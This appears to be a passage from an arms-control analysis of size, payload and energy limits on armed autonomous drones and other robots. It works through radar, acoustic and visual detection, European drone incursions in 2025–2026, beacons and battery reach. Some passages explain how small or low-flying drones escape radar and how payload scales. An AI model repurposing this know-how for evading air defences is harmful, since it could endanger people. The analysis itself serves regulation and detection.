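If two robots have the same design and materials, their masses are proportional to the cube of their lengths. Halving the length also halves the width and height, so the volume and mass fall to an eighth (½ × ½ × ½). If the payload remains the same share of the total mass, it also falls to an eighth.

In a database of small drones, Altmann and Suter found both the take-off mass and the weapon payload of ten armed types. The drones weighed between 1.8 and 15 kg and carried between 0.2 and 2.5 kg of weapons. The payload was 11 to 31% of the take-off mass, with an average of 19%. Altmann and Suter expect roughly the same range for armed drones shorter than 20 cm.

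The table applies these shares to an imaginary drone that is 1 m long and weighs 5 kg, and to larger and smaller copies of it.

| Length | Take-off mass | Payload at 11–31% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 40 kg | 4.4–12.4 kg |
| 1 m | 5 kg | 0.55–1.55 kg |
| 0.5 m | 625 g | 69–194 g |
| 0.2 m | 40 g | 4.4–12.4 g |
| 0.1 m | 5 g | 0.55–1.55 g |

The cube rule is only a rough guide when designs differ. For a drone as long as the Black Hornet, a 16.8 cm military reconnaissance helicopter, it predicts a mass of 24 grams, but the Black Hornet weighs 33 grams. The rule fails badly for the Crazyflie 2.1, a civilian quadcopter 9 cm across. A copy of the imaginary drone scaled down to that size would weigh less than 4 grams, but according to Altmann and Suter the Crazyflie can lift a payload of 15 grams. A limit on length therefore does not reliably limit payload, and a regulator who cares about payload should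 include a payload limit in the rule.

Russell's minimum payload of 5 kg would ban roughly the same machines as Altmann and Suter's minimum length of 2 m. At the average payload share of 19% of weight, a drone that carries 5 kg weighs about 26 kg, and in the imaginary design it would be about 1.7 m long. At Russell's higher threshold of 20 kg, the drone would weigh about 105 kg and be about 2.8 m long. Either payload threshold would ban all ten armed types in the database if they were autonomous.

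Missiles need their own threshold. Altmann and Suter estimate that payload makes up 50 to 75% of a small missile's launch mass, because its motor burns only briefly and needs relatively little propellant. A missile can therefore carry two to seven times as much as a drone of the same mass. If a treaty covered only drones, a state could replace some of them with small missiles, though these fly for a much shorter time and can't circle while looking for a target.

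### How many fit in a container

Russell's figure of a million drones per container is barely possible. A 40-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves 67 cubic centimetres for each device, or a cube about 4 cm on a side. The container can also carry only roughly 26 tonnes, so each device could weigh at most 26 grams, less than a Black Hornet.

Now suppose a treaty sets a minimum of 20 cm, and the smallest legal drone packs into a box of 20 by 20 by 5 cm. Each box takes up 2,000 cubic centimetres, so about 33,000 fit in the container. With a minimum of 50 cm and boxes of the same proportions, about 2,100 fit.

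The 20 cm minimum size cuts the number of drones in a container by a factor of 30, but each drone has 30 times the volume. If density and payload share stay the same, each drone carries 30 times as much explosive, and the total in the container is unchanged. The minimum size therefore limits how many separate targets one shipment can attack, but it makes each drone more dangerous.

Even the reduction in numbers depends on how the treaty defines size. The folding surveillance aircraft in the 2008 survey for the US Navy has a wingspan of 41 cm but fits in a container of about 20 by 10 cm. If that container is as deep as it is wide, roughly 32,000 of these aircraft would fit in a shipping container, almost as many as rigid drones half as wide as the aircraft's wingspan. Under a limit on wingspan, the folding aircraft would count as larger than those drones, although it takes up about as much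 space in transit.

A minimum mass avoids this problem, because folding a drone does not make it lighter. If each drone had to weigh at least 5 kg, the container's weight limit alone would keep it to about 5,200 drones, however well they folded. This is an advantage of Russell's version of the rule, which uses mass, over Altmann's, which uses length, although an inspector can judge length at a glance.

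### The case for a maximum

A robot that goes out of control or falls into the wrong hands can do harm by crashing or by using its weapons. A size limit reduces both kinds of harm, but not equally.

The energy of a crash is half the robot's mass multiplied by the square of its speed. The Fire Scout that strayed towards Washington had a gross weight of 1,430 kg. A version scaled down to half the length would weigh about 180 kg and, at the same speed, would hit the ground with an eighth of the energy. Speed matters even more than mass. The Tu-141 that crashed in Zagreb weighed about six tonnes and had been flying over Croatia at 700 km/h. At that speed its kinetic energy was about 113 megajoules, equivalent to 27 kg of TNT, not counting its bomb.

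Most armed drones are much slower, and their explosives matter far more than their impact. According to Russell, the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack quadcopter, has a top speed of 90 miles an hour (40 m/s) and a payload of 3 pounds (1.4 kg). At 40 m/s, each kilogram of the drone has 800 joules of kinetic energy, while a kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, roughly 5,000 times as much. Capping a slow armed robot's explosive payload therefore limits the damage it can do more than capping its total mass. Mass and speed are the quantities to limit for a heavy unarmed robot, such as a supply vehicle that a hijacker might drive into a crowd.

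Export controls already include a rule of this kind. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries, asks its members to be most restrictive about exporting missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The payload figure is based on the estimated weight of a country's first nuclear weapon. The rule does not stop members from building such machines for themselves. But its threshold comes from a particular harm, while Altmann's threshold for small robots came from what inspectors could see and what armies already owned.

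If a size limit leads armies to buy more robots, it may also lead them to make those robots more autonomous. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms, argued that people cannot control very large numbers of drones. He also warned that because drones in a swarm share information, one drone's mistake may be repeated by 10,000 others. A limit on the size of each robot could therefore lead to a larger accident than the one it was meant to prevent.

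### Why one rule cannot do both jobs

No single size limit can make robots both easy to spot and weak. Raising a minimum makes the smallest legal robot more powerful. In the imaginary design, raising it from 0.2 to 2 m multiplies that robot's payload by 1,000. Lowering a maximum makes the largest legal robot weaker, but it leads designers towards machines that are easier to hide and to ship in bulk.

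Even if a regulator sets both a minimum and a maximum size, for example 0.5 m and 2 m, the largest legal robot of a given design will have 64 times the mass of the smallest. The range also has to be wide enough for robots that do very different jobs, so a regulator would probably need several size classes, each with its own limit on the number of robots.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which in 1990 capped the number of tanks, aircraft and other major weapons on the continent, shows why size classes matter. Its definition of a combat aircraft does not require a crew or a minimum weight. Altmann and Suter point out that, if the definition is read literally, an armed drone of any size would count the same as a fighter jet against a country's quota. They doubt that armed forces would accept this. In 2013 Altmann had suggested dividing winged combat drones into classes at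 empty masses of 100 and 1,000 kg. Countries could own more light drones than heavy ones, but only a few times as many, because large numbers of light drones could be useful for a surprise attack.

### Small drones already in service

In 2005 a ban on small robots would have been preventive, because armed forces hardly had any. Many now use the Black Hornet, a small drone that carries several cameras and can fly for 25 minutes. Altmann's original rule would ban it, but the later version would not, because it covers only armed drones.

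Civilian drones create a larger difficulty. The DJI Mavic, a popular camera drone, measures 38 cm diagonally, which is within Altmann's range of 0.2 to 0.5 m. A size limit at the top of that range would ban it for farmers, surveyors and hobbyists as well as soldiers. Exempting unarmed drones would solve this but bring back the problem Altmann tried to avoid. Altmann and Suter report that Ukrainians converted many Mavics into weapons by fitting them to drop small explosive charges, and that Russians tried the same.

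The next table shows where some existing machines fall. The Perdix is an unarmed American research drone, 103 of which flew as a swarm in 2016. The Switchblades are American loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it.

| Minimum for armed drones | Types too small to be armed | Types just large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | Crazyflie 2.1 (9 cm) | Black Hornet (16.8 cm) |
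| 0.2 m | Black Hornet | Perdix (30 cm), DJI Mavic (38 cm) |
| 0.5 m | Perdix, DJI Mavic | Switchblade 300 (69 cm), Kargu-2 (78 cm) |
| 2 m | Switchblade 300, Kargu-2, Switchblade 600 (about 1.8 m) | Geran-2 (2.5 m) |

The lower thresholds would be easier to agree on because they would ban little. Of the 24 armed types in the database in May 2021, none was smaller than 0.2 m, but all were smaller than 2 m, and 19 were in service or on sale. By January 2023 the United States had sent Ukraine more than 700 Switchblades and about 1,800 Phoenix Ghosts, a similar weapon.

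Since then small armed drones have become ordinary ammunition. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025, mostly small quadcopters that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with such drones, which it had smuggled deep into Russia on lorries. President Zelensky said 117 were used. The attack damaged long-range bombers, so small drones can do strategic harm in numbers far below Russell's million. A minimum size of 0.2 m would not have affected the attack, whereas 2 m would have made the drones illegal. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is likely to accept a 2 m minimum while the war goes on.

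Drones above a minimum size can also be dangerous. The Geran-2 that struck an apartment block in Galați in May 2026 had a wingspan above every minimum that Altmann and Suter propose, so those limits would not have protected the residents.

Kallenborn suggested that major powers might still support a ban on small drones because cheap drones threaten their expensive ships and aircraft. He recalled a study by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which about four of eight attacking drones got past a destroyer's defences. But half of the eight were Israeli Harops, which carry about 50 pounds (23 kg) of explosive and would still be legal under a minimum payload of 20 kg. Banning small drones would therefore remove only part of the threat to the ship.

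Without waiting for a treaty, an owner who wants to contain a runaway robot can choose the lightest one that will do the job and limit the explosive it carries. A lighter robot is harder to see, but bright paint like the Hellcat's or a transponder like the Fire Scout's can help. An army would not want either in combat, but it could use them in tests and training at home, which is when the Hellcat, the Fire Scout and the Shadow went astray.

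## Checking that a robot of that size would be detected

A minimum size rule makes a runaway robot easier to stop only if somebody's sensors detect a robot of that size early enough. The main sensor for aircraft is radar, which detects larger targets from farther away, but the gain in range is much smaller than most people would expect.

### How radar range depends on the target

A radar transmits radio waves and measures the echo. The waves spread out on the way to the target, and the echo spreads out on the way back. Each leg weakens the signal with the square of the distance, so the echo weakens with the fourth power. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) gives the radar equation, in which the received power is proportional to σ/R⁴, where R is the distance and σ is the target's radar cross-section, the area in square metres that expresses how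 strongly it reflects radar. Since a radar needs a minimum echo strength to detect a target, its maximum range is proportional to the fourth root of σ.

Suppose a radar detects a target of 1 square metre at 30 km. The fourth root of 0.01 is about 0.316, so the same radar detects a target of 0.01 square metres at about 9.5 km. If the target flies straight at the radar at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the warning time falls from nearly 17 minutes to just over five.

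Small drones are close to the bottom of that range. A jet typically has a radar cross-section of about 100 square metres and a small quadcopter about 0.1, according to *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (2023). The survey *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026) lists about 1 square metre for a person and 0.01 for a bird. It also gives 0.1 square metres as the usual threshold for calling an aircraft stealthy, so an ordinary hobby quadcopter roughly meets the threshold without being designed for stealth.

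### Why length is a poor guide to cross-section

A robot's shape affects how easily radar detects it as much as its size does. *Cell-Free Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) gives formulas for the radar cross-section of simple metal objects: πr² for a ball of radius r, and 4πA²/λ² for a flat plate of area A that faces the radar, where λ is the wavelength. At 10 GHz, a common radar frequency with a wavelength of 3 cm, a ball 20 cm across has a cross-section of 0.03 square metres, and a square plate 20 cm wide has a cross-section of 22 square metres. Both objects would satisfy a 20 cm minimum, but a radar would detect the plate five times as far away. If the plate turned a little, most of the reflection would miss the radar. Metal also reflects strongly, while fibreglass and some composites reflect much less.

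*Radar Cross Section Based Statistical Recognition of UAVs at Microwave Frequencies* (Ezuma, Anjinappa and colleagues, 2021) reports the radar cross-sections of six commercial drones, each measured in an echo-free chamber as it was turned through a full circle in steps of two degrees. The table lists the paper's average cross-section for each drone and adds the range at which a radar would detect it if that radar could detect a target with a cross-section of 1 square metre at 30 km.

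| Drone | Cross-section at 15 GHz | Range | Cross-section at 25 GHz | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Matrice 600 | 0.068 m² | 15.3 km | 0.185 m² | 19.7 km |
| DJI Phantom 4 Pro | 0.031 m² | 12.6 km | 0.058 m² | 14.7 km |
| DJI Mavic Pro | 0.020 m² | 11.2 km | 0.024 m² | 11.8 km |

The Matrice 600 is 1.13 m across, about three times as wide as the Mavic, but its detection range is only about a third longer at 15 GHz and two thirds longer at 25 GHz. These figures are averages over all directions. In another set of chamber measurements, *A Unified RCS Modeling of Typical Targets for 3GPP ISAC Channel Standardization* (2025) found that a drone with a rectangular body reflected most strongly from the front, back and sides, and much less at angles in between.

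A minimum size matters more for radars with long wavelengths. When a metal ball is much smaller than the wavelength, its radar cross-section depends on the sixth power of its radius, so halving the radius cuts the cross-section to a 64th and the detection range to about a third. *Dim and Small Target Detection for Drone Broadcast Frames* (2025) warns that drones under 250 grams may escape radar altogether. A 20 cm drone can weigh far less than that, so the lower proposed size threshold would permit robots that a radar might never detect.

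### Low flight, terrain and birds

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a robot can pass undetected behind a hill or a row of trees. Suppose a radar antenna stands 10 m above flat ground, and a line of trees 20 m high stands 1 km away. The lowest unobstructed beam rises 10 m with every kilometre. At 9.5 km, where the example radar could first detect a target of 0.01 square metres, the beam is more than 100 m up, and the robot, or a bigger one, can fly underneath.

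Estonia's radars detect objects flying below 100 m only intermittently, its defence minister, Martin Herem, said in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Lithuania's seven long- and medium-range radars also have difficulty with small, low-flying objects, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw.

Even when the echo reaches the radar, the software may discard it. Engineers design air-traffic and air-defence radars to suppress echoes from small, slow, low objects, because otherwise birds and ground reflections would fill the screen. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) points out that small drones share these characteristics. It gives a radar cross-section of 0.02 square metres for one hobby quadcopter and notes that a flying bird has a similar one.

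Spinning propellers produce a distinctive pattern in the radar echo, which can distinguish a drone from a bird. But the propellers are usually plastic, and their echo is 100 to 300 times weaker than the body's. A radar may therefore detect an object well before it can identify it. An aircraft without propellers does not produce this pattern.

### Detection trials

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the largest public trial, testing detection equipment at five airports with 14,772 flights by 42 drones in five patterns. Lyons and Patterson (2024), in *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*, report that 62% of the detection technologies, which included radar, cameras and radio receivers, completed the programme, compared with only 33% of the technologies for stopping drones. The presentation gives no detection distances or false-alarm rates, so a regulator cannot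 use it to set a minimum size.

Insurance Journal (2018) reported that radars in FAA tests missed hovering drones and produced many false sightings. In a two-week trial in New Jersey in April 2025, the FAA flew more than 100 home-built and commercial drones and said the equipment detected and identified all of them, according to Mobility Engineering's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace*. A perfect detection rate means less without the number of false alarms, because a detector that sounds constantly would also catch every drone.

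The false-alarm rate measured for a radio-based drone detector depends heavily on the test. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues, 2026) reports scans for three commercial drones under three conditions: background signals only, a controller switched on without a drone, and a controller linked to a drone. With eight-second scans, the detector separated linked drones from background with 99.2% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two. But it also reported a drone in 30 of the 60 scans in which only the controller was on. A test against background signals alone would not have revealed this weakness. Radio detection is also poorly suited to finding runaway robots, because a robot that has lost its link and is following a stored route may transmit nothing.

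Microphones can detect a robot that transmits nothing, but their range is short. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) cites a study in which cheap microphones picked up drones at up to 100 m, with 99% accuracy. A drone flying at 30 m/s covers that distance in just over three seconds. Estonia would need nearly 1,500 such microphones to cover its 294 km border with Russia, even in a single line. Larger engines can be heard from further away. Estonia's official advice to residents, in Kriis.ee's *Stray drone*, is that a sound like a moped's in a dark sky very probably comes from an attack drone.

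False alarms also limit detection. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) cites rates of 8 to 15% for acoustic detection in realistic surroundings. If a microphone checks for drones once a minute and 10% of the checks produce false alarms, its operators will receive 144 a day.

A minimum size most improves detection by cameras and human eyes, because the distance at which they can make out an object is proportional to its length, whereas radar range is proportional only to the fourth root of the object's radar cross-section. In ideal conditions, a person with normal sight can just resolve an object 20 cm wide at about 700 m and one 2 m wide at about 7 km. Haze, darkness and low contrast with the background shorten both distances, and the observer has to be looking in the right direction.

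### Detecting, identifying and stopping

The drones that strayed or flew into European countries in 2025 and 2026 tested these sensors outside controlled trials. Defenders had to detect each drone, identify it and stop it, and they failed at each step in different cases.

On 24 August 2025, an attack drone exploded in a field near Koruste, in southern Estonia. Estonian surveillance had not detected it. An expert explained in Baltic News' *Estonia to learn drone defense from Ukraine after airspace breach* that the drone arrived near the Latvian border, where Estonia had no sensors because it did not consider an internal EU border dangerous. A larger drone would have escaped detection just as easily. Border sensors also would not have warned of the drones that Ukraine launched from lorries deep inside Russia in June 2025.

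By December 2026 Estonia had counted 39 entries by Ukrainian drones that year, spread over 12 days. Six drones fell on Estonian territory, including one that hit a power station chimney. Authorities found the wreckage of another near Aakre in August and still do not know when it entered the country. The count covers only the incursions Estonia knows about, so it leaves out any drones that entered and left undetected.

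Latvia had sensor data but could not interpret it in time. After a report of an explosion on 18 October 2026, its armed forces analysed their surveillance records and searched for two days, then stopped because the information was inconclusive. The wreckage of a drone was found in a forest six days after the report, according to Daily Baltic's *Authorities find foreign drone wreckage in Alūksne forest* (2026).

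Denmark had the opposite problem, with many sightings but no wreckage. Reports of drones over Danish airports in September 2025 led to months of police work. In June 2026, B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reported that eight of Denmark's 12 police districts had finished investigating and that none of the eight could establish that illegal drones had been there. *Endnu en politikreds melder om manglende dronebeviser* (Poulsen, 2026) reported that Copenhagen's police could neither confirm nor rule out drones over the city's airport.

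Poland detected most of the Russian drones that crossed its border on the night of 9 September 2025, but the counts differ. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) gives the prime minister's figure of 21, while Newsday (2025) reported 19 airspace violations. United24 Media reported that a Polish general later put the total at 23. The general also said that several carried explosives, including some that had been mistaken for harmless decoys. Polish and allied forces shot down three or four. Others broke up in mid-air, which the general said may have caused confusion about how many had been intercepted.

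An incident in Lithuania in November 2026 shows that tracking a robot may not be enough to stop it. According to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026), the military detected a drone from Belarus at about 1:20 a.m., and fighter jets found it near Kaunas. The pilots held their fire over the city and later tried twice to destroy the drone, but failed. The drone, whose type officials did not know, flew on to Latvia. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) adds that sensors also detected dozens of suspected weather balloons moving towards the border that night, which somebody had to tell apart from drones.

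Herem said that Estonia has the means to destroy drones, but that keeping those means ready around the clock would require more than 1,000 people to serve all year in peacetime.

An owner who has lost a robot has some advantages over these countries. The owner knows that it is missing, what it looks like and where it last was, and can tell the air force not to mistake it for an attack. But these advantages disappear if the robot reaches a country whose government has heard nothing from the owner.

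### Working back from warning time to size

A regulator can work backwards from the warning time defenders need to the smallest radar cross-section a robot should have. Suppose defenders need ten minutes to identify a robot, decide what to do and reach it. At 30 m/s the robot covers 18 km in that time. If the local radar can detect a target with a cross-section of 1 square metre at 30 km, the robot needs a cross-section of at least (18/30)⁴, or 0.13 square metres, to be detected at 18 km. None of the six drones that Ezuma and colleagues measured has an average cross-section that large at 15 GHz, and only the Matrice 600 does at 25 GHz.

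If the defenders need 15 minutes instead, the required cross-section rises fivefold, to 0.66 square metres. A slightly slower response therefore requires much larger robots, and speeding up the response may be easier than enforcing a larger minimum size.

The regulator should check the calculation by flying the smallest permitted robot past the actual sensors. The test flights should include low routes behind trees and hills, hovering, and the angles from which the robot reflects least. Sensor operators should not know when a robot is coming, and the regulator should count their false alarms over several ordinary days, including days with many birds. The result applies only to that place and equipment, so an army that moves its robots to another base has to repeat the test.

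### Ground and underwater robots

Radar helps little with ground robots. The ground, buildings and vehicles all return echoes, and woods or houses can block the robot's own echo. Radars that pick out moving objects can confuse a robot at walking pace with a person, and they lose it when it stops. Searchers are more likely to find it with cameras and heat sensors on aircraft, by its tracks, or through a report from the public. A large robot is easier to see in daylight on open ground, but in a forest or a town even one the size of a car can be hard to find. Fences and gates around the training area may be a better safeguard than any size rule.

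Radar does not work underwater because seawater absorbs radar waves within centimetres, so navies use sound instead. Active sonar sends out a pulse and measures the echo, so it has the same fourth-power loss as radar, and the water also absorbs some of the sound. Passive sonar picks up the robot's own noise, which makes only a one-way trip, but a small electric robot may be very quiet. Passive detection depends more on the robot's loudness than on its length. Waves, shipping and layers of water at different temperatures interfere with sonar, so a detection distance measured in one sea may not hold in another.

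A more dependable approach is to have the robot signal its presence. Airliners' flight recorders carry a beacon that emits sound pulses when it is under water, and newer beacons do so for at least 90 days. An underwater robot could carry a similar beacon. If something went wrong, the robot could also drop a weight, float to the surface and transmit by radio, although it might then be a hazard to ships.

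### Built-in aids to detection

Aircraft and ground robots can also carry equipment that makes them easier to detect, which may help more than setting a minimum size. The simplest is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send radar waves back the way they came. At 10 GHz, a reflector made of square plates with 10 cm edges has a radar cross-section of about 4.2 square metres, some 200 times that of a Mavic Pro. It would nearly quadruple the distance at which a radar could detect the Mavic, whereas tripling the drone's width would increase its original detection distance by two thirds at most. But one corner covers only some directions, and a cluster of eight that covers most of them would measure about 20 cm across and create drag.

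*3D Genetic Metamaterials for Scattering Maximization* (2024) describes an outdoor trial of a lighter design, a small engineered reflector attached to a drone. The researchers flew the drone from a starting point 40 m in front of a radar and repeated each flight three times. At 9.6 GHz, the radar detected the drone for at least two seconds longer with the reflector than without it, which the researchers equate to roughly double the detection distance and 16 times the radar cross-section. At 10.8 GHz the reflector made hardly any difference, so an owner who relies on one has to know which frequencies the searching radars use.

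A transponder is a radio that replies to a radar's interrogation signal. Because the aircraft transmits the reply itself, the reply weakens with the square of the distance, instead of the fourth power as a radar echo does, and the aircraft's size does not affect it. The reply can also include an identity and an altitude, and controllers learned from the Fire Scout's transponder that its link was lost. Remote identification is similar, but for civilian drones. American rules require most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio to anyone nearby. If a drone calculates its position by satellite navigation, false navigation signals can make the broadcast position wrong, but searchers can still take a bearing on the transmission.

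Paint and lights help people recognise a robot at close range. Unlike the other aids, they work only if the robot is large enough to see.

| Aid | Needs power? | Can a remote intruder disable it? | Can an enemy use it to find the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflector | No | No | Yes, with a radar of the right frequency |
| Bright paint | No | No | Yes, at close range |
| Transponder or remote identification | Yes | Yes, if the robot's main computer controls it | Yes |
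| Coded beacon | Yes | Yes, if the robot's main computer controls it | Only by picking up its replies |

These aids help only if someone has a sensor in the right place. A hill that hides a drone from a sensor also hides the drone's reflector, and it may block a transponder's signal.

### Hiding from the enemy but not from the owner

Armies will object that if a robot's owner can find it, the enemy can too. The objection is sound for reflectors and bright paint, and the practical answer is to remove them before combat.

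A coded beacon partly solves this problem in combat. It stays silent until it receives an encrypted signal that only the owner can send, and then it replies. Military aircraft have long used coded signals and replies to tell friends from enemies. An enemy with a receiver in range can still pick up a reply, but the owner can reduce that risk by keeping replies short and signalling the beacon only after losing the robot.

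A beacon that answers only its owner also does not help other people who may urgently need to find the robot. If the robot strays across a border, as the Tu-141 did on its way to Zagreb, the neighbour's air traffic controllers would depend on the owner to notice the loss, admit it and share the position within minutes. A beacon that switches to an open distress signal after a long silence from the owner would help the neighbours, but an enemy could then find the robot by jamming its radio for long enough.

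The beacon has to be separate from the robot's main computer, as a safety switch does, or someone who hijacks the robot could turn the beacon off or make it report a false position. It also needs its own antenna, and a battery that outlasts the robot's main power supply, because a search may continue for days after the robot comes down, as it did for the US Army's Shadow.

A remote intruder can't disable a separate beacon, but someone who captures the robot can remove the beacon or block its signal by putting the robot inside a metal building. The owner may then have to search using only the robot's last reported position and an estimate, based on its remaining energy, of how far it could have gone.

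## How far and how long an energy limit lets a robot go

To estimate how far a lost robot could have gone, its owner needs to know how much energy it had left, how quickly it uses energy and how fast it moves. Endurance is the usable energy divided by the power the robot draws. Reach is endurance multiplied by speed. The area to search is π times the square of the robot's reach.

### A worked example

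A quadcopter that weighs 2 kg, including a 0.5 kg lithium-ion battery, can carry about 125 watt-hours (Wh) of energy, since good lithium-ion batteries store about 250 Wh/kg.

Most of that energy goes into staying in the air. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2021) gives the power needed to hover as (mg)^1.5 / (ηr√(2πρN)). Here mg is the drone's weight in newtons, r is the radius of each propeller, N is the number of propellers, ρ is the density of air, and η is the propellers' efficiency, typically about 0.6. With four 8-inch (20 cm) propellers, the example drone needs about 257 W at the propellers. Its motors waste about a quarter of the electricity they receive, so the battery must supply about 340 W and lasts 22 minutes. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) the drone can travel about 20 km in that time, so the area to search is about 1,240 square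 kilometres, roughly the size of Los Angeles.

This calculation assumes that flying forward takes the same power as hovering. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza simulated dozens of drones and found that flying at the speed that gives the longest range takes about 9% more power than hovering, which would cut the reach to about 18 km. Someone clearing an area should still use 20 km, because the larger figure is safer.

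The shortcut formulas are less reliable for range than for endurance. They predict a range of 32 km for the DJI Mavic 3, close to the manufacturer's 30 km, but 24 km for the Mavic 2, a third more than the manufacturer's 18 km. For the 15.5 kg Matrice 600 Pro, they predict only 5.4 km, assuming a speed of 20 km/h, and the manufacturer gives no range for comparison. But the drone can fly at about 65 km/h, which over its 18 minutes of endurance would take it 19.5 km, a safer limit to plan for.

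Wind can also extend a drone's range. A tailwind of 10 m/s would carry the example drone an extra 13 km in 22 minutes. Searchers who know the wind can keep the same 20 km circle and move its centre 13 km downwind. Someone planning a safety zone doesn't know which way the wind will blow, so they have to allow for 33 km in every direction, an area of about 3,400 square kilometres.

A drone also flies farther when it is lighter. According to *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight* (2026), the least energy a drone needs to fly a given distance is proportional to its mass. If 0.4 kg of the example drone's 2 kg is a weapon, the drone can fly 25% farther without it. A regulator should therefore calculate reach for an unloaded drone.

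### Better batteries and better airframes

Doubling the energy a battery stores per kilogram doubles the drone's reach and quadruples the area to search. Altmann and Suter report that lithium-ion batteries improved from 90 Wh/kg in 1991 to nearly 300 in 2019, close to their physical limit, and that an American consortium was aiming for 500 with other lithium designs. The American company Amprius announced a 500 Wh/kg cell in March 2023, the month Altmann and Suter's study appeared.

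Half a kilogram of 1991 batteries would give the example drone a reach of about 7 km and a search area of 160 square kilometres. At 500 Wh/kg, the same mass would give it 40 km and almost 5,000 square kilometres. A limit on battery mass would loosen every time batteries improved, so the limit should be in watt-hours.

Even a limit in watt-hours has to depend on the type of aircraft. A quadcopter holds itself up with its propellers, while an aeroplane gets its lift from its wings and needs much less power. Suppose a 2 kg aeroplane has ten times as much lift as drag and turns half of its battery's energy into forward thrust. With 125 Wh it could fly about 115 km, nearly six times as far as the quadcopter.

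The owner also has to prevent people from fitting extra batteries. Replacing a 0.5 kg payload with a second battery would double the example drone's reach without adding weight. A closed compartment with room for only one battery makes this harder, though a captor with a workshop could rebuild the compartment.

### Ground, underwater and fuel-burning robots

The next table compares the example drone with three real machines, using figures published by their manufacturers and the US Air Force. Spot is a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and the REMUS 100 is a small torpedo-shaped vehicle that navies use to look for mines.

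| Machine | Energy carried | Endurance | Speed | Reach | Area within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example quadcopter | 125 Wh | 22 minutes | 54 km/h | 20 km | 1,240 km² |
| Spot | 564 Wh | 90 minutes | 5.8 km/h | 8.6 km | 230 km² |
| REMUS 100 | 1 kWh | 22 hours | 5.4 km/h | 119 km | 44,000 km² |
| Predator | About 3,600 kWh of fuel | 24 hours | 135 km/h | 3,240 km | 33 million km² |

Spot is the easiest to contain because it is slow and uses a lot of energy per kilometre. Fences, rivers and bends in the road would reduce its actual reach further. The REMUS draws only about 45 W, an eighth as much as the quadcopter, although it weighs 37 kg. Water supports its weight, so it needs energy only to push itself forward and run its electronics.

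Underwater gliders need even less energy, so an energy limit offers little protection against them. A pump makes the glider slightly heavier or lighter than the surrounding water, and its wings turn the sinking and rising into forward motion. In 2009 a glider from Rutgers University crossed the Atlantic, about 7,400 km, in 221 days on one set of batteries.

Petrol holds about 12,000 Wh/kg, 48 times as much as the example battery. A small engine wastes about three quarters of that energy, but a kilogram of fuel still does about 16 times as much work as a kilogram of battery. The Predator's official range is 770 miles (1,240 km), but 24 hours at cruising speed would take it more than two and a half times as far. To limit it to the quadcopter's 20 km, its crew would have to load less than three litres of fuel, which might not be enough for it to take off and climb. An energy limit can therefore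 keep a small battery-powered drone near its base, but it can't do the same for a long-range drone without preventing it from doing its job.

### What a robot can do after it stops moving

A robot that no longer has enough power to move may still have enough to operate a sensor, a radio or a trigger. The battery that keeps the quadcopter in the air for 22 minutes could power a 0.5 W sensor for 250 hours, or about ten days. If the electronics drew only 0.01 W while waiting for a signal, the battery could last more than a year.

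Flying leaves some of this energy unused. Hoang, Nyboe and colleagues (2024) found in *Autonomous Overhead Powerline Recharging for Uninterrupted Drone Operations* that their 4.3 kg drone could hardly take off once its battery fell below 45%, because the voltage was too low. If the same were true of the example drone, it could be stuck on the ground with 56 Wh left, enough to power the 0.5 W sensor for almost five days.

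A quadcopter lying in a field with an explosive charge on board could therefore endanger a recovery team long after it had run out of power to fly. The owner should calculate both how long the robot can move and how long anything on board can still act. A separate small battery for the weapon's electronics can shorten the second period, especially if the weapon is permanently disabled when that battery runs down.

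### Ammunition as a second limit

Limiting ammunition also limits harm, because it caps the number of shots a robot can fire however long its battery lasts. But a machine gun firing 600 rounds a minute would use up 400 rounds in 40 seconds, so an ammunition limit does not give people time to intervene. It also does nothing to prevent spying or a collision. A robot that has run out of fuel can still fire any rounds it has left.

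Limits on energy and ammunition work best together. In tests and training, an army can often run the robot without live ammunition, which protects people even if the robot needs a full tank. In combat, the army can load only the ammunition the mission requires. It can also store ammunition and batteries in different places so that nobody who seizes one store gets both.

Lasers and other weapons that run on electricity remove this second limit. A 10 kW laser that is 30% efficient uses about 46 Wh for a five-second shot. A vehicle with a 5 kWh battery could fire it about 100 times, and recharging the vehicle would also reload the weapon.

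### Ways to replenish energy

All these limits assume that the robot cannot get more energy. Altmann and Suter, who studied small aircraft, thought that energy harvesting could power sensors and auxiliary systems but was far too weak to propel militarily useful armed drones. This still holds for small aircraft in flight. Solar cells covering the example quadcopter's upper surface, about 300 square centimetres, would produce about 7.5 W in full sun, some 2% of the power it needs to fly.

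But a robot that can land does not need to harvest energy as fast as it uses it. The same solar cells could refill the battery in three or four sunny days, and the drone could then fly another 20 km. A robot can resupply much faster from power lines, charging docks or captured fuel.

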